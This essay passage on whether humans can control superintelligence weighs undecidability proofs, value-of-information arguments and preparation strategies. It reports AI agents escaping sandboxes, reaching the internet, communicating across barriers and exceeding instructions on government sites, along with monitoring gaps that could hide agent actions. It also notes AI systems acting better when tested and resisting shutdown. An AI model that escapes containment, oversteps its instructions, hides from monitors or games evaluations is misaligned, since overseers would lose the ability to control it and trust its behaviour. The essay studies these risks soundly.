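In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They suggest that developers could instead assemble a model from operations already proved to be aligned, and require it to finish after a limited number of steps. Current language models are far from this, because developers have to test them to find out how they behave.

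A system that keeps changing is harder to verify. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that people could in principle verify one fixed system at one moment. But he argues that no general method can determine whether a safe system will remain safe after it next modifies itself. He adds that a second AI could not solve this by inspecting the first, because it would have to be just as general and would need its own inspector. He concludes that only a system that has stopped developing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

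CSER's reply applies here too, since developers do not have to allow every possible modification. They could let a system make only changes that were proven safe, though it would then have to reject some safe changes that nobody could prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. If the sacrifice were large, a company racing its competitors might refuse to restrict its system in this way, even though no theorem prevented it from doing so.

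These proofs rule out a very demanding kind of control. Haider, for instance, argues that complete control is unattainable, but defines it as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, which people do not have even over a dog. Whether people could have *enough* control depends on the machine. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a superintelligence could escape quickly only if it found a flaw, had the information and access to exploit it, and acted before people responded. Whether it could do so would depend on how people had built and connected it, not on its intelligence alone. Bostrom, however, argues that a superintelligence might work out a great deal from very little evidence, so people could not rely on keeping information from it.

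### Agar's doubt, ten years on

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Nicholas Agar (2016) says the problem gets too much attention. He accepts that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to kill everyone. But he thinks AI research is very unlikely to produce one, so he sees no reason to delay the research.

Agar compares two unsolved problems. In 2016 perhaps nobody could build an electric car that would travel 600 km on one charge, but it was reasonable to expect one because batteries were steadily improving. Carmakers have since built such cars. Nobody knew how to bring a live tyrannosaur from the past either, and it would have been odd to start building a cage for one. Agar thinks the control problem is like the battery problem, because he expects progress in AI to solve it.

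Agar's main reason is that machines will learn to act in the world gradually. The first ones will be clumsy, so people will notice their bad behaviour and correct it before the machines become dangerous, as parents do with children. If a cleaning robot starts ramming people, for instance, its makers can reprogram it. He therefore expects many second chances, where Yampolskiy expects none. He also expects AI systems to restrain one another.

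He was right that AI agents would develop gradually and that developers would have chances to correct them. But he imagined programmers rewriting lines of code, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that changing those numbers for one purpose can have unintended effects.

The agents were also less clumsy than Agar expected. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of their sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running software. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in software, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across the barriers between them, so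 nobody should assume that several AI systems will automatically restrain one another.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is more sceptical than Agar. It argues that machines can never have general intelligence like a human's, because developers would have to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If so, nobody will ever have to control a superintelligence. But OpenAI's agents did not need general intelligence to get out of a sandbox, so people may still lose some control over AI even if this argument is correct.

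Agar compares the remaining risk of extinction to a jogger's risk of a heart attack, which the benefits of exercise can outweigh. But a jogger chooses the risk and endangers only his own life. Agar also warns that delaying AI research would delay the solution to the control problem. OpenAI's experience partly supports him, since its own agents found the flaws, but the company had stopped training its most capable models while it fixed them.

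### The pauses of 2026

That was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed the July disclosure of the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the second in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. The company said it expected it would need to "hit pause" again. According to The Tribune, it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

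The pauses are fairly good evidence that a developer can still stop building for a while and repair its constraints. OpenAI also said its tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. But outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs are adequate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said in October that they had not verified the fixes. Agar's second chances depend on people noticing what goes wrong, so a gap in monitoring is more serious than most other flaws.

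By late September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei did so in an essay that month. Condon reports that President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, and they planned to discuss it again on 18 and 19 November. The channel would help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure and each government had to find out whether the attack was deliberate, but it would not limit what either country builds. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an AI arms-control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

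### Which humans?

OpenAI could pause its own training, but not anyone else's. The US government could try to stop every company on its territory, but it could not order Chinese companies to stop. Trump's refusal shows that he did not want to slow development, which is different from being unable to. A citizen can vote, protest or refuse to work for an AI company, but can rarely decide the outcome alone.

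AI systems can also affect people who have almost no control over them. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Those organisations could improve their own security, but they had not decided to build the agents or chosen the agents' goals, and they could not switch them off.

*On Controllability of AI* quotes a "global" version of the control problem, which requires people to prevent any advanced AI anywhere from escaping human control. It also quotes a simple proof that this is impossible. Even if one group builds a perfectly safe AI, somebody else can remove its safety features and distribute copies that nobody can recall. The proof depends more on people than on mathematics, because that person must first obtain the program and enough computers to run it. Governments and companies could make both hard to get, especially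 while the most capable systems need enormous data centres.

Someone who says that humans cannot control AI may mean only that no person, company or state can do it alone. Humans have more control together, since there would be no superintelligence if everybody stopped building advanced AI. No single government can make that decision for humanity, but governments could establish joint control by reaching an agreement and enforcing it.

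## Is the question idle if humans have no control?

Suppose governments never reach such an agreement, and a company builds a superintelligence that nobody can contain, bargain with or switch off. Put as strongly as possible, the moot-question objection to asking how it would treat people is:

1. A question is worth asking only if some answer to it could change a choice.
2. Humans will have no choice that affects how a superintelligence treats them.
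3. So no answer to the question of how it would treat them could change a choice.
4. So that question is not worth asking.

This argument is a reconstruction, because the writers who come closest to making it each give only part of it. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he hasn't thought much about whether an AI would kill most people. One reason is that he finds a 10% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable, just as he would a 90% chance, so the exact figure hardly affects how much he cares about AI risk. Soares says he doesn't think about it much either. But both work on alignment, which would be strange if they believed step 2.

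Step 3 does not follow from step 2. You cannot change how a hungry tiger will treat you, but knowing how it will treat you helps you decide whether to open its cage. Similarly, a government that cannot influence a superintelligence's attitude to people might still be able to decide whether anyone builds one. The objector therefore has to add the premise that people cannot prevent or delay building it either.

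The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge came close to saying so. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "Singularity" for the point at which minds greater than human ones take over technological progress. He argued that if this can happen, it will, even if every government is terrified of it, because automation gives such a large economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also thought it impractical to confine such a mind. But he wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", and compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, though he admitted that it may not be clear which push is the right one. So even someone who thinks that people can neither prevent nor contain a superintelligence can reject step 2.

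The objection therefore holds only if people have already lost every kind of control, including control over building and shaping AI. Proof that humans will be powerless in 2040 would not show that they are powerless now.

### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers called a similar argument the *argos logos*, or Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero reports it in *On Fate*, which is available in Latin and English at The Logic Museum. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover with or without a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, a doctor will not help. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

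Cicero points out that the argument works without fate, as long as the statement "you will recover" has always been true or always been false. *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) states the first step in general form: if an event will occur, it will occur whether or not you take some action.

That step confuses the claim that you will recover with the claim that you would recover whether or not you called a doctor. The second does not follow from the first. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients with a fever recover with a doctor's help, and that only 50 of the 100 would have recovered without it. It was true from the beginning that those 90 would recover, but at least 40 of them would have died if they had trusted the Idle Argument and not called a doctor.

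Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, so he needed a reply. According to Cicero, he separated simple events, which happen whatever anyone does, from complex ones, which fate joins to other events ("condestinate" in the translation). If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman, because fate has settled both together. Likewise, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he must also have an opponent. In the same way, fate may have settled both that you will call the doctor and that you will recover. Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) gives a modern version of the reply, in which precautions may save you and, if they do, you were fated to take them.

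Cicero's example of a simple event is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this inapt because the day of Socrates's death depends on what he does. A better example would have been that Socrates will die eventually.

How a superintelligence treats people looks much more like the birth of Oedipus, which depended on what his parents did, than like human mortality, since people die whatever they do. Somebody has to build the machine, choose what to train it on and decide when to release it. Even if there is already a true answer to how it will treat people, those decisions may be part of what makes the answer true. The argument that "it will either respect us or not, so it makes no difference what we do" is the Idle Argument, which Chrysippus's reply refutes.

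But Chrysippus showed only that a settled outcome does not by itself make an action pointless. He did not show that any particular action works. Once a patient has symptoms of rabies, death is almost certain with or without a doctor, which is a claim about medicine, not fate. The careful version of the moot-question objection is likewise a claim about causes, whereas fatalism, as the Blog of the APA points out, makes no reference to causation. The objector therefore needs evidence that nothing people do will make a difference.

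Timing matters with rabies, as it does with the asteroid, because a vaccine given soon after the bite nearly always prevents the disease. Similarly, if people can influence a superintelligence only before it exists, that is also the best time to ask how it would treat them.

Cicero reports that the sceptic Carneades found Chrysippus's reply poorly thought out and preferred a different argument. If prior causes fix everything, then nothing is in our power, but something is, so they do not fix everything. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that one later version of the Idle Argument does work against the Stoics. Someone who thinks the question about AI is idle can raise the same worry. How an AI treats people may depend on what its developers do, but competition may fix what they do. Vinge called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of people's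 natural competitiveness.

This is a forecast about human beings, and believing it can help make it come true. A government that is certain its rivals will never sign a treaty will not send anyone to negotiate one. Yudkowsky describes something similar among AI researchers in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). He writes that many of them think they are heading for a catastrophe, but that others would go on if they resigned, and so "they might as well keep going". Suppose there are 1,000 such researchers and each resignation would delay the work by a day. One resignation would make almost no difference, but if they all resigned and the delays added up, the work would be late by nearly three years.

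### What an answer would be worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Suppose one government can decide whether anybody builds a superintelligence now or waits, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI would respect humans by default. It rates the possible results out of 100:

| | The AI respects humans (40%) | It does not (60%) | Expected value |
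|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| **Wait** | 60 | 50 | 54 |

Waiting is worth less than building if the AI would have respected people, because people would go without its benefits for years, but it is worth much more if the AI would not have. Without further information, the government should wait, which has an expected value of 54.

If it could learn the answer first, it would build in the good case and wait in the bad one:

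0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70

The answer is therefore worth 70 − 54 = 16. Nothing the government does in this example affects whether the AI respects humans, so step 2 of the objection is true. The answer is still valuable because it affects whether the government should build the AI.

Suppose other countries will build a superintelligence whatever this government decides. The government then has only one option, so the answer is worth 0. The objection describes this case correctly, but few people can be certain that they are in it. If there is a 5% chance that the government's choice takes effect, the answer is worth 5% of 16, or 0.8.

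Even 0.8 points is a lot because the scale covers everyone's fate. If 100 points stand for eight billion people living well, and each life counts equally, then 0.8 points stand for 64 million of them. For a citizen with a one-in-a-billion chance of determining the outcome, an answer would still be worth slightly more than one life. These figures are invented, and people who distrust multiplying tiny chances by huge numbers will distrust the last one most. But whatever the figures, the value of an answer shrinks in proportion to people's control, and it reaches zero only when they are certain that they have none.

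Information can also be worthless to someone with complete control. In the example, building is better than waiting only if the chance that the AI respects humans is above 5/9, or about 56%. If the government already knew that the chance was between 10% and 50%, it would wait whatever the exact figure, and would gain nothing by learning it. If waiting were worth 98 in the good case instead of 60, the threshold would be about 96%. Christiano's remark makes sense on figures like these, because someone who thinks that people lose little by being careful should be careful whether the chance is 10% or 90%.

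### Answers that cannot change the outcome

The objection also assumes that an answer is worth having only if it could change a choice. A patient with an incurable disease may want to know how long she has left, so that she can arrange her affairs and visit her brother. A person who expected a superintelligence to take over in ten years might stop paying into a pension however she thought it would treat people, but might have children only if she thought it would treat them well. People who could not control a superintelligence could also prepare in more organised ways, or try to persuade it. *epistle to the successor* tries persuasion by setting out reasons to preserve humanity, in the hope that they end up in training data.

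The assumption still holds, as the objector can point out, because these are still choices. But step 3 of the argument fails, because the answer has now changed several choices.

Other cases count against the assumption that only useful answers are worth having. The family of a sailor lost at sea will want to know how he died, even if nobody can do anything about it and the answer won't change how they live. If the assumption were true, they would have no reason to ask. People may also want their hope, dread or grief to fit the facts. Someone who dreads a superintelligence that would be kind is making a mistake, though it may not affect anything she does.

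People also need an answer to judge those who build AI. Suppose two companies each release a superintelligence, and both machines treat people well. One company had strong evidence that its machine would do so, and the other had no idea. Most people would call the second company reckless, as they would a drunk driver who got home safely. But they can't make that judgement without knowing what the evidence at the time showed about how the machines would behave. Likewise, those of Yudkowsky's researchers who keep working have done something much less serious if the machines will probably respect people than if they will probably kill everyone.

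These reasons make the question worth asking, but they don't necessarily justify spending much money on it. If people really have no influence over AI, research on how it would treat them deserves about as much funding as research on the fall of Rome. A historian can study Rome without claiming that her work will save lives, but she would struggle to justify taking money from a hospital to do it.

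### A wall across the future

An objector may also argue that nobody could answer the question. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that at the Singularity "our models must be discarded". He distinguished a mind that is faster than a human one from a mind that is better, and thought that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years without reaching any human insight. If a superintelligence is to people as people are to dogs, people might think about its motives for centuries without understanding them.

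Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge, debated on an email list whether superintelligent beings would be understandable. A beginner playing a chess champion can predict that he will lose, but he can't predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could would be a champion too. Predicting whether a superintelligence would respect humans is more like predicting the result than the moves. It requires knowing something about the machine's goals, which people may be able to influence or study while the machine is still simple.

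Vinge still speculated about what might happen to humans. He guessed that extinction was possible and might not be the worst outcome, and he suggested looking at how people treat animals. He also recalled I.J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge remarked that this advice "may be moot" at such a late stage, and that most of his friends did not believe in it because it is hard to explain what the stronger party would gain. But he thought that if people managed to follow the rule, this might be some evidence that such kindness is plausible in general.

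Partial knowledge may be enough to guide the decision. Suppose the government in the example cannot learn the answer for certain but can pay for a study that is right 80% of the time. If the study is favourable, the chance that the AI respects humans rises from 40% to about 73%, and the government should build. If it is unfavourable, the chance falls to about 14%, and the government should wait. The expected value with the study is 60.8, so the study is worth 6.8. If the study were right only 60% of the time, a favourable result would raise the chance to just 50%, below the 56% threshold. The government would then wait whatever the result, so the study would be worth nothing. In this example, a study has to be right more than about 65% of the time to be worth anything.

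It is quite possible that no present method is that reliable. Experiments on today's models do not show how a much more powerful system would treat people. But even if the future is unknowable, the government still has to choose, and its ignorance does not make the choice unimportant. Ignorance is a reason for caution, and on these figures the government should wait.

The claim that nobody can know anything about a superintelligence also conflicts with step 2, because saying that human choices will not affect its behaviour is a prediction. If its behaviour is completely unpredictable, people cannot know that it will ignore everything they did before it took over.

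### Effort taken from prevention

Even if the question can be answered, working on it takes time that people could spend on something else. Soares says he does not think in depth about whether humans would survive a takeover because he is "mostly focused on making the future of the physical universe wonderful". Compared with that, he thinks it doesn't much matter whether an AI would leave people on an asteroid, sell them to an alien zoo or kill them.

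Whether the question is idle depends partly on what a person values. Suppose someone gives 100 points to a future in which people direct the use of billions of galaxies, 1 point to one in which they survive on a small reservation, and none to extinction. Learning whether an AI would leave humans a reservation would hardly matter to that person. It would matter a great deal to someone who gave the reservation 90 points because her children would be alive there. One reader of Soares's post replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the universe. Soares accepts that many people say this, but guesses that they would change their minds on reflection. Neither offers evidence, though the reader's view seems more likely.

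How to divide effort between prevention and inquiry also depends on what a person already expects. In the example with a 5% chance of control, assume that somebody else builds the AI if the government's choice fails. Each extra percentage point of control is then worth 0.14 points to a government that does not know how the AI would treat people, and 0.30 to one that does. Control is worth more to people who know when to use it, so prevention and inquiry support each other here. But suppose the government initially sees only a 5% chance that the AI would respect humans. It expects 5 from building and 50.5 from waiting, and knowing the answer would raise the expected result only from 50.5 to 52.5. Each extra percentage point of control is now worth about 0.46 without the answer and 0.48 with it, so the government should put nearly all its effort into prevention.

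Soares is about that pessimistic, so he has good reason to spend his time as he does, but someone who thinks the chance is 40% has good reason to spend some time on the question. People who disagree about whether the question deserves attention are therefore largely disagreeing about its answer, and they can't settle that without giving the question some attention.

### Hope and recklessness

A hopeful answer might make people careless. Greenblatt, who thinks it fairly likely that many people would survive a takeover, seems aware of this danger. He adds that it would be "totally insane to depend on this", or to think that the chance of survival makes the situation acceptable.

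The example gives an idea of how large this danger is. Suppose the true chance that the AI would respect humans is 40%, but the government reads a reassuring book and comes to believe it is 60%. The government builds and gets an expected 40 points instead of 54. It loses 14 points through false hope, almost as much as it would have gained from the truth. If the true chance were 60% and a gloomy book led the government to believe it was 40%, the government would wait and lose only 4 points. With these payoffs, anyone who studies the question should take more care to avoid false hope than false gloom.

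Despair can make people reckless too, as Yudkowsky's researchers show. If alarmed experts hid a hopeful answer, they would lose trust when it came out. The reader who challenged Soares on what people value also thought accuracy matters here, for the same reason climate activists should not falsely claim everyone will soon die if governments miss an emissions target.

Another reader objected more sharply to the arguments that an AI might spare humans in exchange for something aliens would give it, writing that they amount to giving up. In this reader's view, people rely on helpful aliens only when they have lost all hope of solving the problem, and the aliens' help hardly depends on anything people do now.

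This is sound advice. Stopping work on alignment because aliens might pay for human brains would be a terrible bet. But people can consider what would happen to them after an AI takeover while still trying to prevent one. The possibility of such aliens also matters even though people have no influence over them. If aliens would pay an AI to keep people alive, people are less likely to die in a takeover, and this affects how much risk they should take. It should affect that decision very little, however, because the evidence for such aliens is so weak.

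### Could trying to control AI make things worse?

According to the objection that the question is moot, what people do about a superintelligence makes no difference. But Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that, under some assumptions, people who try to make AI safe do harm.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which will improve her grip and let her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. If you refuse, she will break a few bones. If you help, she may die. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

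1. A safety failure will happen at some point. (They count an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI is likely to be more powerful when it happens.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So people should not adopt safety measures.

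Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle, in which reasoning that seems sound leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. The reasoning does not apply to every precaution. For example, hospitals should still sterilise scalpels, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous each year.

The argument against safety measures depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose the damage that AI could do doubles every year, and that it fails after three years without safety measures, doing 8 units of damage, or after six years with them, doing 64. If failure is certain, the measures make the damage eight times worse. But if they also have a 90% chance of preventing failure, the expected damage is only 6.4 units, which is less than the 8 expected without them, so people should adopt them.

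Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures could keep up for long. If the same measures postponed a failure for ten years, the damage would be 1,024 units, and the measures would need a better than 99.2% chance of preventing it. Safety measures depend on fallible people who write the code and enforce the rules. The measures also have to be precise, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. If AI systems both improve safety and create danger, the balance between the two will fluctuate, and a brief lapse does more harm when the systems are more powerful.

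This is a serious worry about measures that only delay a failure, but the damage cannot keep doubling as the example assumes. Once an AI can kill everyone, further delay does not raise the number of deaths, and it gives people extra years of life. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that the damage may have no maximum, because an AI might enslave and torture people forever. Their argument therefore depends on how an AI would treat the humans in its power. The damage is limited if the AI would kill them quickly or leave them alone.

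They also consider the reply that people learn from failures. They answer that if it is wrong to help the climber once, it is wrong to help her on every later climb. But people can learn from incidents much smaller than the failures the paper defines. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, even though they killed nobody. Some measures also make a failure less harmful as well as less likely. With handles fixed to the rock, the climber could climb higher and also grab one as she fell. Cappelen and his co-authors concede that giving her these could be a great idea.

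The remaining reply assumes that a catastrophe is certain whatever people do. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total death toll will fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should obviously save it. By the same reasoning, even if AI will eventually destroy humanity, people should still prevent the smaller disasters before then.

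Cappelen and his co-authors answer that the final catastrophe isn't certain, since a superintelligence might ignore people as people ignore most ants. They add that fewer accidents might attract more investment and hasten the catastrophe. The strength of their first answer depends on how likely a superintelligence is to leave humans alone. If Soares is right that an indifferent AI would use up everything on Earth, that is unlikely, and the case for preventing the smaller disasters is stronger. To decide whether to fund safety work now, a government that took the argument seriously would therefore have to estimate how a superintelligence would treat people it had no need to fear.

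## What each answer implies for preparation

Once a government has estimated how a superintelligence would treat people, it still has to decide what to do. AI systems might respect humans by default, only if developers shaped their values in time, only as part of a bargain, or not at all.

### If AI systems would respect humans by default

If a superintelligence would treat people well no matter how a company built it, delay would mostly keep people from its benefits. Governments should then let companies build it fairly soon, and concentrate on stopping people from misusing weaker systems in the meantime. Developers should also avoid training AI systems to always obey their owners, because an owner could order a system that would otherwise treat people well to do something cruel.

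The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh considers this answer plausible in an opinion piece for Arab News. He suggests that people project their own taste for power onto machines. Humans evolved their drives under scarcity and tribal competition, and an artificial mind need not inherit them. It might discover that cruelty and domination are inefficient. His evidence is that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest.

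He adds that he does not mean intelligence in the usual sense. This weakens the argument, because a machine could be very dangerous without being intelligent in his sense. Domination is also inefficient mainly when the victims have some leverage, and humans might have none over a superintelligence.

Rafizadeh himself says that people must take the catastrophic risks seriously. Petersen argued more carefully that a superintelligence would be ethical, but gave this only about a 30% chance. That is well below the 56% at which building becomes the better choice for the government in the earlier example. If people relied on AI being kind by default and were wrong, they could lose everything and have no chance to try again.

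### If developers have to shape their values in time

If AI systems would be kind only when developers made them so, as most alignment research assumes, developers should learn how to do this before anybody builds a superintelligence. The best-known recent proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI and won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks.

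Hinton wants developers to give AI systems something like a mother's care for her child. He made the proposal at a conference in Las Vegas, as Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports, and repeated it at a festival in Tenerife, which ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) describes. Put together, his argument is roughly this:

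1. AI systems will become more intelligent than people, and clever ones will try to stay alive and get more control.
2. People could not keep such systems submissive for ever.
3. A mother is far more capable than her baby, but its crying can determine what she does because she cares about it.
4. A machine with similar care would not remove it, even if it could rewrite its own code. A mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.
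5. So developers should build this kind of care into AI systems while they still can.

Step 4 is Bostrom's point that agents tend to preserve their final goals. This helps only if AI systems care about humans to begin with, and Hinton does not think they do. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them.

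*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to turn the idea into a design for neural networks. The design requires the machine to put caring for people ahead of its own reward, so that harming them never becomes worthwhile, however valuable its other goals become. This would give people something closer to a right than slight caring would, since a large enough gain can outweigh slight caring.

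The drawback of strict priority is that nearly every action carries a tiny risk to somebody. A machine that put avoiding any risk to people above all its other goals could not send a parcel by van, and it might not let people drive. Designers would have to decide how much risk is too much, and a clever machine might find many ways to advance its other goals while keeping the risk just below that limit.

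Some critics reject the comparison with mothers. TechCentral.ie argues that people reach for it because they have no satisfying engineering answer to the control problem. It cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's point that maternal instincts in humans are closely tied to chemistry and physiology. This is a good reason to doubt that software could have a mother's feelings, but Hinton needs only a machine that protects people as reliably as a good mother protects her child. The lack of an engineering answer is a more serious problem. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first.

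Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In LeCun's design, a machine can act only to achieve the goals people give it, within built-in guardrails. These include empathy and subservience to humans, along with simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He also observes that parental instincts extend to other species, so that people protect helpless animals, even ones they might otherwise eat. This suggests that care can reach beyond a creature's own young, but it is not very comforting, because people still eat some animals they find adorable, such as lambs.

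A commenter on *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* objects that instincts are easy to hack. A reed warbler, for example, will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's begging triggers the same response as a nest full of warbler chicks. An AI system whose care depended on signs of human distress or happiness might likewise look after something that produced those signs more strongly than humans do.

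AI systems might also only pretend to care about humans. A commenter on *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI* compares AI systems that companies train to be liked with a narcissistic mother who acts lovingly in public but not at home. In Tenerife, Hinton warned that AI systems might detect when they are being tested and behave better, which he called a "Volkswagen effect" after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

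Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disagrees with Hinton's aim. According to Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025), she thinks humans must remain in control from the beginning. Her view is more attractive if control can last, because Hinton's proposal would put humans in the position of a baby, which influences its mother but does not govern her. His proposal is for the case in which control cannot last. Even then, it offers humans good treatment rather than freedom in Sparrow's sense, and unlike babies, they would never outgrow their dependence.

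If AI systems would have been kind anyway, people would lose some time and money by shaping the systems' values with great care. They would lose far more if the shaping appeared to work but did not, because developers would then release a system that acted kindly only while it had a reason to.

### A modest fallback

Developers might fail to give a superintelligence broadly good values but still succeed in giving it a firm regard for human survival. The economist James Miller, who wrote *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, puts humanity's chance of survival at 10% to 40%. He thinks humanity's best hope is that even unaligned systems would find it useful to preserve people and give them a small part of the universe's resources. If survival is likely to depend on such a small motive, it seems sensible for developers to try to strengthen it.

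Whether a fallback is worth the effort depends on how much it would reduce the chance of full alignment. Suppose developers who work only on full alignment have a 30% chance of success, and humans survive 30% of the failures. Humans then have a 51% chance of surviving. If the developers moved some of their effort to a fallback, their chance of full success might drop to 25%, while the share of failures that humans survive might rise to 50%. Humans would then have a 62.5% chance of surviving.

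More people would live under the second plan, but the future might still be worse on average. If full success is worth 100 points, extinction 0 and bare survival *s*, the first plan is worth 30 + 0.21*s* and the second 25 + 0.375*s*, so the fallback is better if *s* is above about 30. Someone like Soares, who thinks a small reservation for humans is worth hardly anything compared with the whole universe, should choose the first plan. Most parents probably value their children's survival enough to justify the fallback.

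The example assumes that the fallback can work when everything else has failed. Soares doubts this, because whatever ruined the rest of the machine's values would probably ruin the fallback too. If the fallback raised the chance of survival after a failure from 30% to just 35%, it would be worth having only if *s* were above about 95. A good fallback would therefore have to fail for different reasons from the main plan.

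A fallback could also do harm if developers specified it badly. A machine that strongly prioritized keeping humans alive but gave no weight to their happiness might keep them alive in misery. Chakrabarti's "Epistle to the Successor" (2025) asks future AI systems not to "replace" humans, and defines the word broadly enough to cover such an outcome. Its definition includes killing or enslaving people, making them suffer much more than they do now, and damaging the environment they need. Preventing all of these is a better target than survival alone but harder to specify, and Chakrabarti admits that the definition is vague and inconsistent.

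### If humans can only bargain

If AI systems would respect humans only in return for something, people should bargain while they still have leverage. Salib and Goldstein would do this by giving AI systems contract and property rights, since in their model both sides keep the peace so that they can keep trading. People should also avoid giving up leverage by accident, for instance by letting machines take over every power station before the two sides have agreed on anything.

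Some writers hope that AI systems will repay good treatment even after humans have nothing left to trade. In a Newsweek opinion piece, the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they stand to gain so much if he exists. Istvan thinks that AI could become practically godlike this century, so people should give robots rights, kindness and support once their intelligence begins to rival ours. A grateful superintelligence might protect or even reward its makers.

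He considers other plans inadequate. He thinks people will not stop developing AI, just as they did not stop building nuclear weapons. If people do nothing, a superintelligence might resent them, perhaps for the damage they have done to the planet. If they upload their minds and merge with early AI systems, those systems may feel violated.

A well-known weakness of Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish the behaviour that others reward. Istvan's wager has the same weakness. A superintelligence might favour the people who gave rights to machines, but it might equally favour those who built it fastest, or those who never pretended that a chatbot was a person. It might also feel neither gratitude nor resentment.

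Degroot (2026, *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*) gives a reason for kindness toward AI that does not depend on gratitude. He argues that humanity should align itself with AI's needs, as well as aligning AI with its own, because exploiting increasingly capable machines has disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism. He thinks these echoes matter even if machines can never truly think like people. He would also like alignment to help machines understand what they are, which he thinks could lead to a bright future on a shared planet.

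The comparison with colonies is a useful warning about how easily people find excuses for using others. But colonised peoples had needs before anyone conquered them, whereas developers largely create whatever needs an AI system has. Aligning with those needs is also hard if nobody can identify them. When Mikaelson and colleagues tested how models traded off things like shutdown and leisure, most combinations showed no coherent preference.

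The main objection to all these plans is that concessions may hasten the loss of control. An AI system that owns property can buy computers, and one with a right not to be modified can keep bad goals. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10% and half of all takeovers would kill everyone, so the risk of extinction is 5%. If giving AI systems rights raised the chance of a takeover to 12%, their goodwill would have to raise the share of takeovers that humanity survives from 50% to more than 58% to make people any safer. If rights raised the chance of a takeover to 20%, that share would have to exceed 75%.

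Some concessions don't carry this danger. One commenter on Miller's letter to future AI systems suggests promising to slow down or archive AI systems rather than ever turning one off completely. A stored file has no power over anyone, and an AI system that expected to be stored might have less reason to resist shutdown. If AI systems turned out not to care, the only loss would be some disk space.

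### Letters to future AI systems

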